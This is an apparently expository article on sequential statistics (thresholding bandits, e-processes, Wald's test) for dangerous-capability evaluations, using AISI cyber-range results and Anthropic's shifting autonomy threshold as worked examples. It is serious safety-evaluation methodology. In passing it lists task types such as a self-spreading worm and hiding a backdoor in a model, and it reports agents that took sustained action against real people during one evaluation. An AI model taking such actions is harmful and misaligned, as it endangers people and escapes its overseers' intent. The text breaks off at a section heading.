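# Thresholding bandits for dangerous-capability evaluations: adaptive testing with guaranteed error rates

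## What a capability threshold test decides and how it can go wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. On most such tasks, the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next by chance, so the tester has to judge from a limited number of attempts whether the model's success rate is above or below an agreed threshold.

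The statistical theory of *thresholding bandits* addresses this kind of judgement. It covers a tester who faces several tasks at once, chooses which to try next after each attempt, stops when the evidence is good enough, and wants a limit on the probability of a wrong verdict. Nobody appears to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation that uses the whole procedure, though researchers have built and tried most of its parts separately.

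The verdicts matter because developers base decisions partly on them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers' published safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards. Evaluations then help developers judge whether a model has any of these capabilities and therefore needs the safeguards.

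### One task, one rate, two errors

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network in which the attacker already has a foothold. A recent version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

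Each attempt is a *trial*, one run of a model on one test *item* (a question, a prompt or, here, a simulated network). The tester scores each trial as a success or a failure. The *success rate*, p, is the probability that the model succeeds in one trial of the task. The tester can't observe p directly. Six successes in ten trials give an estimate of 60%, but the true rate may be well above or below that.

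The rate also depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. AISI found that raising the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59%, and it saw no plateau. Evaluators use *elicitation* to mean the prompting, tools, token budget and fine-tuning they use to try to bring out what a model can do. A verdict holds only for the elicitation used in the test, and a stronger attacker may get more out of the same model.

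The *threshold*, τ, is the success rate above which the task counts as within the model's dangerous capabilities. Suppose a policy sets τ at 50% for The Last Ones. A *false clearance* is then a verdict of "below 50%" when the model's true rate is above 50%, and a *false alarm* is a verdict of "above 50%" when the true rate is below 50%.

Wrongly clearing a model and raising a false alarm have different consequences. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that these evaluations are typically used to argue that a model lacks the capabilities for misuse and therefore needs no mitigations. A wrongly cleared model is released without the protections the policy intended. After a false alarm, the developer pays for safeguards it did not need or withholds useful abilities from honest customers. More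 testing can correct a false alarm, but it cannot undo a break-in or recall model weights that outsiders have copied.

False clearances may also be more common than false alarms. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a system's estimated danger is the most severe capability that any test has detected. This estimate can be too low but never too high, because the model assumes that tests never report an ability the system lacks. Gaps in testing therefore produce underestimates and delay the discovery that a system has crossed a threshold. The assumption does not hold for counts from ten noisy trials, since a weak system can exceed the threshold by luck.

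The *error level*, δ, is the agreed cap on the probability of a wrong verdict. A cautious policy may set two, such as 1% for false clearance and 10% for false alarm.

### Why a fixed number of trials fits badly

Ten trials provide little evidence about whether a model's success rate is above a 50% threshold. A model with a true rate of 40% gets six or more successes about 17% of the time, so Mythos Preview's six successes are weak evidence that its rate is above 50%. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least nine successes, which a model with a true rate of 70% gets in only 15% of ten-trial evaluations. The other 85% are inconclusive, and if the policy treats "not shown to be above" as "below", the model is wrongly cleared in all of them.

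Close cases need far more data than this. In a coin-tossing example from Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, telling a rate of 50% from one of 60% takes 280 trials if the tester wants a 5% risk of error in each direction. (A sequential test devised by Abraham Wald in the 1940s does the same job in about 138 trials on average.)

Other cases are hardly in doubt. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for a much harder range, with stronger defences and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model with a true success rate of 50% would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of succeeding in all 12. AISI may have learned something from the later runs about how the model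 attacks, but it did not need them to decide whether the model was above the 50% threshold.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* argues that an evaluation that fixes its number of trials in advance cannot adjust to where the uncertainty lies, so it may keep sampling settled cases and use up its budget before resolving the hard ones. It also warns that stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare, since a single success can be what the test is meant to find. Ten failures in ten trials are still compatible with a true success rate of 26%, which would produce such a run one time in twenty. To clear a model against a threshold of 1% at the 5% level, a tester needs 299 consecutive failures.

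Some frontier evaluations now consume hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI, but not every trial is expensive. The fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Antipov, 2026, *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*).

Trials can also do damage. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of them took sustained action against real people. This is another reason not to run trials that can no longer change the verdict.

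### What goes wrong when testers look twice

The natural remedy, checking results as they come in and stopping once they look clear, raises the error rate of an ordinary test. A 5% test raises a false alarm in at most 5% of evaluations if the tester applies it once, after a number of trials chosen beforehand. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm from random variation.

Suppose a model's true rate is exactly 50%, so the verdict "above 50%" would be wrong. The tester runs up to 20 trials, applies the ordinary one-sided test after each one, and declares "above" at the first significant result. The result is significant at five successes without a failure, seven successes with one failure, nine with two, ten with three, twelve with four, or thirteen with five. Counting the sequences of results that reach one of these points gives a false-alarm probability of 3.1% by trial 5,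 5.1% by trial 8 and 9.9% by trial 20, compared with 2.1% for a single test at trial 20.

Longer monitoring raises the false-alarm rate further. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated 20,000 two-group studies in which the treatment had no effect and the researcher checked an ordinary 5% test after every ten participants per group. By the tenth look, 19.5% of the studies had produced a false alarm, and by the hundredth, 37.6% had, compared with 5.1% when the researcher tested only once, at the end.

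Comparisons between AI models have the same problem. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports a simulation of six equally good models. With 200 looks at the data at a nominal 5% level, the standard ranking methods made errors in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with under 4% when there was one planned look. Ramdas and Wang point out that for many common tests, the probability of a false alarm rises to 1 if sampling never ends. Statisticians have long called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

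One fix is to plan when to look at the results and apply a stricter test at each look. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI benchmarks, using a method from clinical trials. One of its stopping rules ends an evaluation once the tester can be confident that the score is above or below a threshold. The tester must fix the number of looks in advance, but a different construction removes that restriction.

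### Evidence that survives any number of looks

Suppose a gambler doubts the hypothesis that a model's success rate is at most 50%. The gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on every trial. Each success multiplies the money by 1.8, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. If the true rate is 50%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair. At any lower rate, the gambler loses money on average. A large gain is therefore unlikely if the hypothesis is true, so it counts as evidence against it.

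The gambler's money is an example of an *e-process*: a running measure of evidence, never negative, whose expected value is at most 1 at whatever moment the tester stops, as long as the hypothesis under test is true. The rule for stopping may depend on all the results so far, though not on future ones. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, develop the theory from this picture of betting. Its central result, which Jean Ville published in 1939, is *Ville's inequality*. If the hypothesis is true and Eₜ is the value of the e-process after t trials, then

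P(Eₜ ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

Suppose the gambler stops on first holding 1/δ units. The expected holding at that point is at most 1, because the game never favours the gambler. The gambler holds at least 1/δ if the plan works and at least 0 otherwise, so the probability that it works, multiplied by 1/δ, is at most 1.

For δ = 5%, the tester declares "above 50%" when the money reaches 20. GPT-6.2 Astra's record on Zero Energy would have taken it through 1.8, 3.2, 5.8, 10.5 and 18.9 to 34.0, so six straight successes would have been enough. A second gambler, with the two multipliers swapped, bets on failure, and the tester declares "below" if that gambler's money reaches 20. Unless the true success rate is exactly 50%, only one of the two gamblers can be betting against a true hypothesis, so the probability of a wrong verdict is at most 5%. To set separate error levels, the tester requires different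 amounts for the two verdicts, for instance 100 for clearance and 10 for alarm.

The actual error rate usually falls below the cap because the gambler's money tends to jump past 1/δ and real testing ends after finitely many trials. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) adds a term for games worse than fair, in which the gambler's money shrinks on average, as it does here whenever the true rate is strictly below the threshold. In Patra and Jha's simulation, e-processes with a nominal error rate of 5% raised false alarms in about 2% of studies.

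This safety reduces sensitivity. When Patra and Jha gave the treatment a modest real effect, their e-processes detected it in 17% to 21% of studies by 200 participants per group and in 89% to 95% by 1,000 per group. An ordinary test planned for 200 per group detected it in 52%.

A *confidence sequence* presents the same kind of evidence as a range of plausible success rates. It is a series of intervals, one after each trial, that all contain the true rate at once with probability at least 1 − δ. An ordinary confidence interval carries its guarantee only for a single sample size chosen beforehand. To build a confidence sequence, the tester sets one gambler against every possible rate p and keeps the rates whose gambler has not yet reached 1/δ. If each gambler spreads the initial stake evenly over all the alternative rates between 0 and 1, the money after s successes in n trials is

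s! (n − s)! / [(n + 1)! · pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ].

For δ = 5% this formula gives the following intervals for the AISI results:

| Model and range | Successes | Interval after the last trial | Verdict at τ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 4% to 73% | undecided |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 19% to 92% | undecided |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 63% to 100% | above |

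The test can therefore stop once the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies such a rule to the rate at which a language model's answers break a requirement, certifying the rate as acceptable or unacceptable once the interval clears the limit. The rule would have ended the test on Zero Energy after eight straight successes. The first gambler needed only six because the odds of 1.8 and 0.2 suit a model that nearly always succeeds. The same gambler would go broke on a model with a true success rate of 60%, whereas spreading the stake evenly would still eventually give the answer.

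### Several tasks at once: the bandit vocabulary

A real evaluation covers many tasks, so the tester must also decide which one to test next. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". An *arm* is a source of trials, here usually one task. The *sampling rule* picks the arm for the next trial, and the *stopping rule* determines when there is enough evidence to end testing. In a thresholding bandit, the tester wants to know which arms have a success rate above τ. With three cyber ranges as arms, a sensible sampling rule would stop testing a range once its interval lay entirely above or below τ and use the remaining trials on ranges whose intervals still contained τ.

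Bandit methods come in two main kinds. With *fixed confidence*, the tester sets the error level in advance, and the number of trials varies with the difficulty of the case. With a *fixed budget*, the tester sets the number of trials, and the probability of error varies. Arviv and colleagues object to bandit methods for model evaluation because they often use up their budget before reaching the desired reliability. This objection applies to fixed-budget methods. A fixed-confidence method keeps sampling until it has enough evidence for a verdict at the chosen error level, and Ville's inequality is one way to justify when it stops. *A General Framework for E-process Stopping Rules in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) makes that link explicit, apparently for the first time, for the related problem of finding the single arm with the highest rate.

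The drawback of fixed confidence is that testers can't predict when the test will end. Halving the distance between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. If the two are equal, a valid test will most likely never stop. Testers therefore often add an *indifference zone*, a band around the threshold (45% to 55%, say) in which they will accept either verdict. They can also cap the number of trials and report "undecided" at the cap. The error guarantee still holds as long as nobody later treats "undecided" as a clearance.

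### What the guarantee rests on

The standard guarantee holds under three conditions. The first is that trials are independent and identically distributed (*i.i.d.*), meaning that they do not influence one another and share one success rate. A test suite that puts its easy items first breaks this condition, and so does an agent that leaves useful files behind for the next run.

The second condition is *stationarity*, meaning that an arm's success rate does not change during testing. The i.i.d. assumption already includes this condition, but it is worth listing separately because evaluators often violate it by fine-tuning the model between trials or replacing test items.

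The general theory of Ramdas and colleagues does not require i.i.d. data. The gambler's game above stays fair or worse for the gambler as long as the chance of success in each trial, given everything that came before, is at most 50%. Without i.i.d. data, however, reaching 20 is evidence only that the chance exceeded 50% at some point in the testing, which is a weaker conclusion than that the finished model succeeds more than half the time.

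The third condition is correct scoring, and collecting more data does not fix scoring errors. If a model declines a hazardous task because of its safety training and the tester records a failure, the count measures willingness instead of ability. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards before the Zero Energy runs. Interrupted runs can also distort the count. EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Astra had completed 11 runs on the range when an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Excluding that run is harmless only if the fault was unrelated to how the attack was going.

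## Anthropic's 2023 autonomy threshold read as a statistical test

A limit on the probability of a wrong verdict only makes sense if people agree on what would make the verdict wrong. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a numerical threshold for dangerous autonomy, and careful readers later disagreed about what the number measured. The disagreement is easiest to see by treating the threshold as a hypothesis to test.

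### A 50% line and five tasks

Anthropic (2023) set the threshold in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's outside account of the policy's history.

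One route to the third level, ASL-3, was "autonomous replication": gathering resources, working through computer systems and surviving without human help. In the main text, Anthropic defined early signs of this ability as a "50% aggregate success rate" on tasks listed in an appendix. There were five:

- setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to steal customers' access keys
- writing a simple worm, run by a language model, that spreads to undefended machines
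- fine-tuning an open model to hide a backdoor in it
- exploiting a database flaw to get free use of a service
- adding an administrator's page to Flask, a web programming tool

Anthropic wanted tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, and it allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt. Ten attempts at each of five tasks could cost about $50,000.

In the appendix, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, which is not the rule the main text would lead a reader to expect. Anthropic reasoned that a model that succeeds 10% of the time could probably be improved to succeed much more often. The model met the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, or three of the five. Anthropic called this threshold conservative and said it was meant to leave a safety buffer below the level of real concern. It also described the five tasks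 as placeholders that would "almost certainly change".

### The dispute over what Anthropic had promised

Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the first model to go through the full process. In Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, the threshold became a "warning indicator" that a model would reach by passing 50% or more of the tasks with at least a 10% pass rate, which the company explained as one success in ten attempts. Opus failed at least three of the five tasks, so it stayed below the threshold.

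The testers replaced some tasks with easier versions, which is a safe way to clear a model, since one that fails the easier version would also fail the full task. They also sometimes stopped before ten trials, either because the remaining trials could not matter or because the model kept failing to make progress. Stopping once three tasks have failed is harmless because the other two cannot change the verdict. Stopping because a task looks hopeless is riskier, since a model with a true success rate of 10% on a task will fail five times in a row 59% of the time. However, the testers could see how the model was failing, which can be much more informative than the number of failures.

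In a longer evaluation report that May, Anthropic called the same score a "yellow line" and combined the two phrasings. A model reached the line with an aggregate success rate of at least 50% on five tasks, where a task counted only after one success in ten attempts. A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* was confused because the "red line" seemed to mean ASL-3, while the yellow-line tests sounded like the ones that had earlier defined ASL-3.

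Another critic charged that the 2023 policy had made the 50% score sufficient for ASL-3, and that Anthropic had quietly demoted it to a warning without amending the policy. An Anthropic employee replied that only the terminology differed, since a yellow line was the score above which testers could no longer rule out the red-line capability. A third reader cited the placeholder language and argued that if the five tasks were only examples, the real threshold had to concern the whole class of similar tasks, of which the test was a small sample.

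The critic withdrew the charge in October 2024, accepting that the policy was ambiguous. Anthropic reached a similar view in a self-review that month. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its latest evaluations, but acknowledges that an ambiguity in the policy "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update".

The argument had no practical consequences because Opus was below the threshold. If it had passed three tasks, Anthropic would have had to decide whether that required stricter safeguards or just a closer look.

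### Three hypotheses in one sentence

Let p₁ to p₅ be the model's true success rates on the five tasks. The wordings can be read as at least three hypotheses about these rates. An invented model with rates of 2%, 8%, 15%, 60% and 90% shows how much the hypotheses differ.

| Reading | The model is above the line if | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Suite average | the mean of p₁ to p₅ exceeds 50% | mean 35%: below |
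| Task count | at least three of the five rates are 10% or more | three tasks: above |
| Wider average | the mean rate over all similar tasks exceeds 50% | five tasks cannot settle it |

The suite average is the natural reading of "aggregate success rate" in the main text. The task count follows the appendix and the model card, and the wider average accounts for the placeholder language.

The task count is the more cautious of the two readings that concern only these five tasks. If at most two tasks have success rates of 10% or more, the mean stays below 46%, even if the model always succeeds on those two. Any model above the line on the suite average is therefore also above it on the task count. The reverse isn't true, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time on three tasks and never on the other two is above the line on the task count with a mean of only 6%.

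Anthropic's one-in-ten rule adds a further complication, because at least one success in ten tries is not the same as a success rate of 10%. If a model's true success rate on a task is p, its chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. A model with a true rate of 10% therefore fails the task 35% of the time, and one with a rate of 6.7% passes about half the time. The invented model's chances of passing its five tasks are 18%, 57%, 80%, and almost 100% for the last two, so it passes at least three tasks in 93% of evaluations.

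An alarm is correct for this model, since it is above the line on the task count. If the 15% task had a rate of 8% instead, only two tasks would reach 10% and the model would be below the line, but it would still pass at least three tasks in 85% of evaluations. The rule leans heavily towards false alarms over misses, which may be what a company wants from a warning sign, but it does not cap the rate of either error at a level chosen in advance.

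One success in ten attempts could also be treated as the definition of passing, rather than as evidence about an underlying success rate. The test then can't be wrong, but only because it no longer estimates anything about the model. Two properly run evaluations of the same model could reach opposite verdicts, and both would be correct.

### What each reading asks of the tester

To test the suite average, the tester judges one number and needs no verdict on any individual task. The simplest method is to pick one of the five tasks at random for each trial. The chance of success is then exactly the mean of the five rates, so a gambler can bet against "at most 50%" under the same rules as in the game described earlier. A more efficient method would give more trials to the tasks whose results vary most. To estimate the invented model's mean as precisely as possible, the tester would give about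 31% of trials to the 60% task and only 9% to the 2% task.

The task count requires solving a thresholding bandit problem, with each task as an arm and τ at 10%, and then counting the arms above τ. The tester can stop before classifying every arm, once three are found to be above τ or three below it. For the invented model, the 60% and 90% tasks are easy to classify, and the verdict depends on the 15% task, which is only five percentage points from τ. The 60% task needs few trials here, although it needed the most for the average.

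For the wider average, the arms are all the tasks that could have been on the list, so the tester has to learn about tasks nobody has run. Running more trials on the same five tasks soon adds little. Suppose the invented model's five rates are equally common in the wider class. Ten trials on each of five randomly drawn tasks estimate the wider mean with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and unlimited trials on those five tasks would only reduce it to 15. Spreading the original fifty trials over fifty randomly drawn tasks would reduce it to about 7.

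Opus's record is weak evidence on this reading. A model that always succeeds on 60% of the tasks in the class and always fails on the rest is clearly above a 50% line, but five randomly drawn tasks would include two or fewer that it can do about 32% of the time. More fundamentally, the calculation assumes random draws from a defined class, and Anthropic chose its five tasks as examples. No stopping rule can fix that, because the guarantee would cover the average of whatever pool the tester actually sampled from.

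So a 1% error level means little without a stated reading of the threshold. Given enough trials on the invented model, a valid procedure with that error level would almost always return "below" if it tested the suite average and "above" if it tested the task count. A company that chose the reading after seeing the results could therefore choose the verdict, however small its δ.

This is a realistic worry even without bad faith. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects Anthropic to modify a risk threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. That may be sensible when the old threshold was badly drawn, but it amounts to testing a new hypothesis, and the error cap for the old hypothesis does not apply to the new one.

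### From success rates to descriptions

Anthropic dropped the numerical autonomy threshold in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons. The company no longer believed that autonomy at the level it first considered required ASL-3 safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. It also thought that tests specified in advance might miss new risks or be far too conservative, so it stopped relying on them and required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Some outside critics thought this made it easier for Anthropic to change its criteria later. Their concern about accountability was reasonable, but the five-task threshold was never as precise as the 50% figure suggested.

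Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed in February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It gave the example of biology, where Claude models passed most of the quick tests. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the trial's results were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

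More trials would not have resolved this. A tester can know a model's success rate on a biology quiz to within a percentage point and still not know whether the model would help someone make a weapon. Sequential testing controls the error in measuring the rate, but testers need separate evidence to judge how dangerous a model with that rate is.

The autonomy tests had a similar problem. METR, an independent evaluator that had advised on the 2023 tasks under its earlier name, ARC Evals, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that most of the company's autonomy evaluations were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

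Under version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, either of two conditions now meets that threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities, plausibly due in large part to automated research and likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at the doubled rate would multiply it by about 81.

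On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged with some uncertainty that the model itself did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

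A forecast about a future model gives a bandit algorithm no arm to sample, because running the current model another hundred times does not test what a future one will do. A company can still track how often its forecasts turn out wrong. Outside judgement also differed on timing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

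OpenAI and Google DeepMind also stated their main thresholds in words in the 2025 versions of their frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set the "High" level for AI self-improvement at an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the higher "Critical" level was to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Like Anthropic's threshold, this one tests the rate of progress, but it requires the acceleration to have happened. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 set a threshold at a model able to automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Both companies used numerical test scores below these thresholds to signal that a model may be near one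 and needs closer examination.

### Where a success rate still decides something

Success-rate tests fit that lower position well. In 2023, Anthropic allowed for staged evaluations in which a model would face the expensive tests only after doing well on cheap ones. A tester who can show that a model almost never completes an easy precursor task has good grounds for skipping the harder ones. This argument no longer applies once models pass the easy tasks, and passing them does not show that a model can complete the harder ones.

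A success rate is better evidence of danger when the task closely resembles the harm. Completing an attack on a simulated company network is much closer to a real break-in than answering biology questions is to making a weapon. A 50% threshold on one of AISI's cyber ranges would still need a justification, but people could debate it in terms of attacks.

Anthropic's current policy leaves room for such thresholds. Alongside its threshold for automated research, Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards. A testable version of the 2023 threshold might read, "With this elicitation, the model's success rate is at least 10% on at least three of these five tasks." Before the first trial, the company would publish this criterion, separate caps on the false-clearance and false-alarm rates, and the action that follows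 each verdict.

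## A sequential test for the absence of one capability

AISI describes how the claim that a model cannot do something fits into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer reports that the model failed the tests, then explains why the tests were good enough to have found the capability. AISI thinks this argument works well for weak systems but says that confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold. For a single task, Wald's sequential test largely solves the statistical problem of how many failures the argument needs.

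### Making absence the claim that needs proof

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that evaluators readily show that a model has a capability but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it lacks one. They propose a one-sided test in which the tester starts from the hypothesis that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold, and clears the model only if the results would be improbable under it.

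A small study that finds nothing does not clear the model under the one-sided test. Many significance tests would make the model look safe after such a study, because they start from the opposite hypothesis, that nothing is wrong.

For a fixed number of independent trials, the tester can do the calculation exactly. If the model succeeds k times in n trials, the probability of a result at least that good for the model, at a true rate of exactly τ, is

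P(at most k successes) = Σ (n choose i) τⁱ(1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to k.

The tester clears the model if this probability, the p-value, is 5% or less. With no successes at all, the sum reduces to (1 − τ)ⁿ. For a threshold of 10%, the smallest workable designs are these:

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 77% |
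| 2 | 61 | 88% |
| 3 | 76 | 93% |
| 4 | 89 | 97% |

All five designs cap the false-clearance probability at 5%, but they differ in *power*, the chance of clearing a model that should be cleared. A tester who requires zero successes in 29 trials will refuse to clear a model with a 2% success rate almost half the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Anthropic's old allowance of ten attempts per task was also too small to rule out a 10% success rate, which takes 29 straight failures.

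Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, give similar advice for experiments on how much a model helps people do harm. They think a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, so they recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter. When a study finds no significant effect, they recommend an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that the effect lies within limits set beforehand.

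Testing several capabilities gives the tester several chances to clear one wrongly. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of capabilities. With five capabilities, each is tested at 1%, and clearing a model on one capability at a 10% threshold takes 44 straight failures instead of 29. The Simes correction sorts the five p-values and compares the smallest with 1%, the next with 2%, and so on up to 5%. If any p-value is within its limit, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the model has all five capabilities. This is easier to achieve, but on its own it doesn't show which capability is missing.

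Vaccaro and colleagues warn that, in tests that start by assuming "no harm", strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks by making it harder to raise an alarm. When the test starts by assuming "hazardous", the same correction is cautious because it makes it harder to clear the model. A developer who only wants a single verdict that all five capabilities are absent needs no correction. If the model has even one of them, that verdict can be wrong only if the test for that capability wrongly clears the model, which happens at most 5% of the time.

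### Wald's test, step by step

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a sequential version, which they say needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. It uses the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Wald developed during the Second World War to check batches of munitions with as little testing as possible. He published the test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

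Besides the hazardous rate, the tester has to name a lower rate that would clearly be acceptable. (Other sequential tests manage without one.) Take 10% as hazardous and 2% as acceptable, with both error levels at 5%. After s successes and f failures, the *likelihood ratio* compares how well the two rates explain the results:

Λ = (0.02/0.10)ˢ × (0.98/0.90)ᶠ.

Each failure multiplies Λ by 1.089 and each success by 0.2, so this is the gambler's game with different stakes. At a true rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, so Λ is an e-process for the hypothesis that the model is hazardous.

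The tester clears the model when Λ rises to an upper boundary A, raises an alarm when it falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise runs another trial. To find A, consider all the sequences of results that end in clearance. Each is at least A times as probable at a true rate of 2% as at 10%, because that is what Λ ≥ A means. Adding them up gives

P(clearance at 2%) ≥ A × P(clearance at 10%).

The tester wants the first probability to be 95% and the second to be 5%, so sets A at 0.95/0.05 = 19. The same argument for alarms gives B = 0.05/0.95, or 1/19.

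These boundaries are approximate because Λ usually jumps a little past them. The actual error rates are typically below their targets as a result, according to TU Berlin's course text *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*. Boundaries of 19 and 1/19 guarantee only that the two error probabilities add up to at most 10%. A tester who wants a proven 5% for each can use 20 and 1/20, which adds one trial to the minimum needed for clearance.

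Logarithms turn the multiplications into steps. Each failure adds 0.0852 to ln Λ, each success subtracts 1.609, and the boundaries are at plus and minus 2.944. Clearance without a success takes 2.944/0.0852 = 34.6 failures, so 35 in practice. Each success costs 1.609/0.0852, or about 19 further failures. The tester can work out the whole plan before the first trial:

| Successes so far | Clear the model once failures reach | Alarm if the latest success came after at most |
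|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | no alarm possible |
| 1 | 54 | no alarm possible |
| 2 | 73 | 3 failures |
| 3 | 92 | 22 failures |
| 4 | 111 | 41 failures |

By *Wald's identity*, the expected total of a series of independent steps equals the expected number of steps times the average step. The average length of the test is therefore the expected total divided by the average step. At a true rate of 2%, the average step is 0.98 × 0.0852 − 0.02 × 1.609 = 0.0513. The total ends near +2.944 in 95% of tests and near −2.944 in 5%, so the expected total is 2.650 and the average length is about 52 trials. At a true rate of 10%, the average step is −0.0843, and the same calculation gives about 31 trials.

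These averages also leave out how far Λ jumps past the boundary, which matters here. Adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences gives an average of about 55 trials at 2% and 38 at 10%, with a false-clearance probability of 4.9% and a false-alarm probability of 3.0%. The estimate for the hazardous model is less accurate because a single success moves Λ so far.

The comparable fixed design, the last one in the first table, uses 89 trials and allows up to four successes. Wald's test uses about 38% fewer trials on average for a model with a 2% success rate, and 57% fewer for one with a 10% success rate. If a model never succeeds, the test clears it after 35 trials, 61% fewer than the fixed design.

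The figure of "up to 40%" is plausible but depends heavily on the design. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated the saving for an idealised test in which evidence arrives continuously. With both errors at 5%, the average saving is 51%. When the two error levels are equal, it is always between 36% and 75%. It grows very slowly as the error levels fall, reaching 74% only when they are about 2 in 10⁴⁰.

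Unequal error levels can reduce the saving. For a cautious policy that allows a 1% rate of false clearance and a 10% rate of false alarm, the formulas of Doerks and colleagues give a saving of about 41% if the model is at the acceptable rate and 66% if it is at the hazardous one. Testing takes longer for the acceptable model because clearance requires stronger evidence under this policy.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any other test with error probabilities no larger than those of Wald's test needs at least as many trials on average at both named rates. The proof assigns a penalty to each trial and each wrong verdict. When trials are independent, the current odds between the two rates contain everything useful in the past results. The policy with the lowest average total penalty is then to continue while the odds are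 in some middle range and stop when they leave it, which is Wald's test.

### When the true rate is between the two

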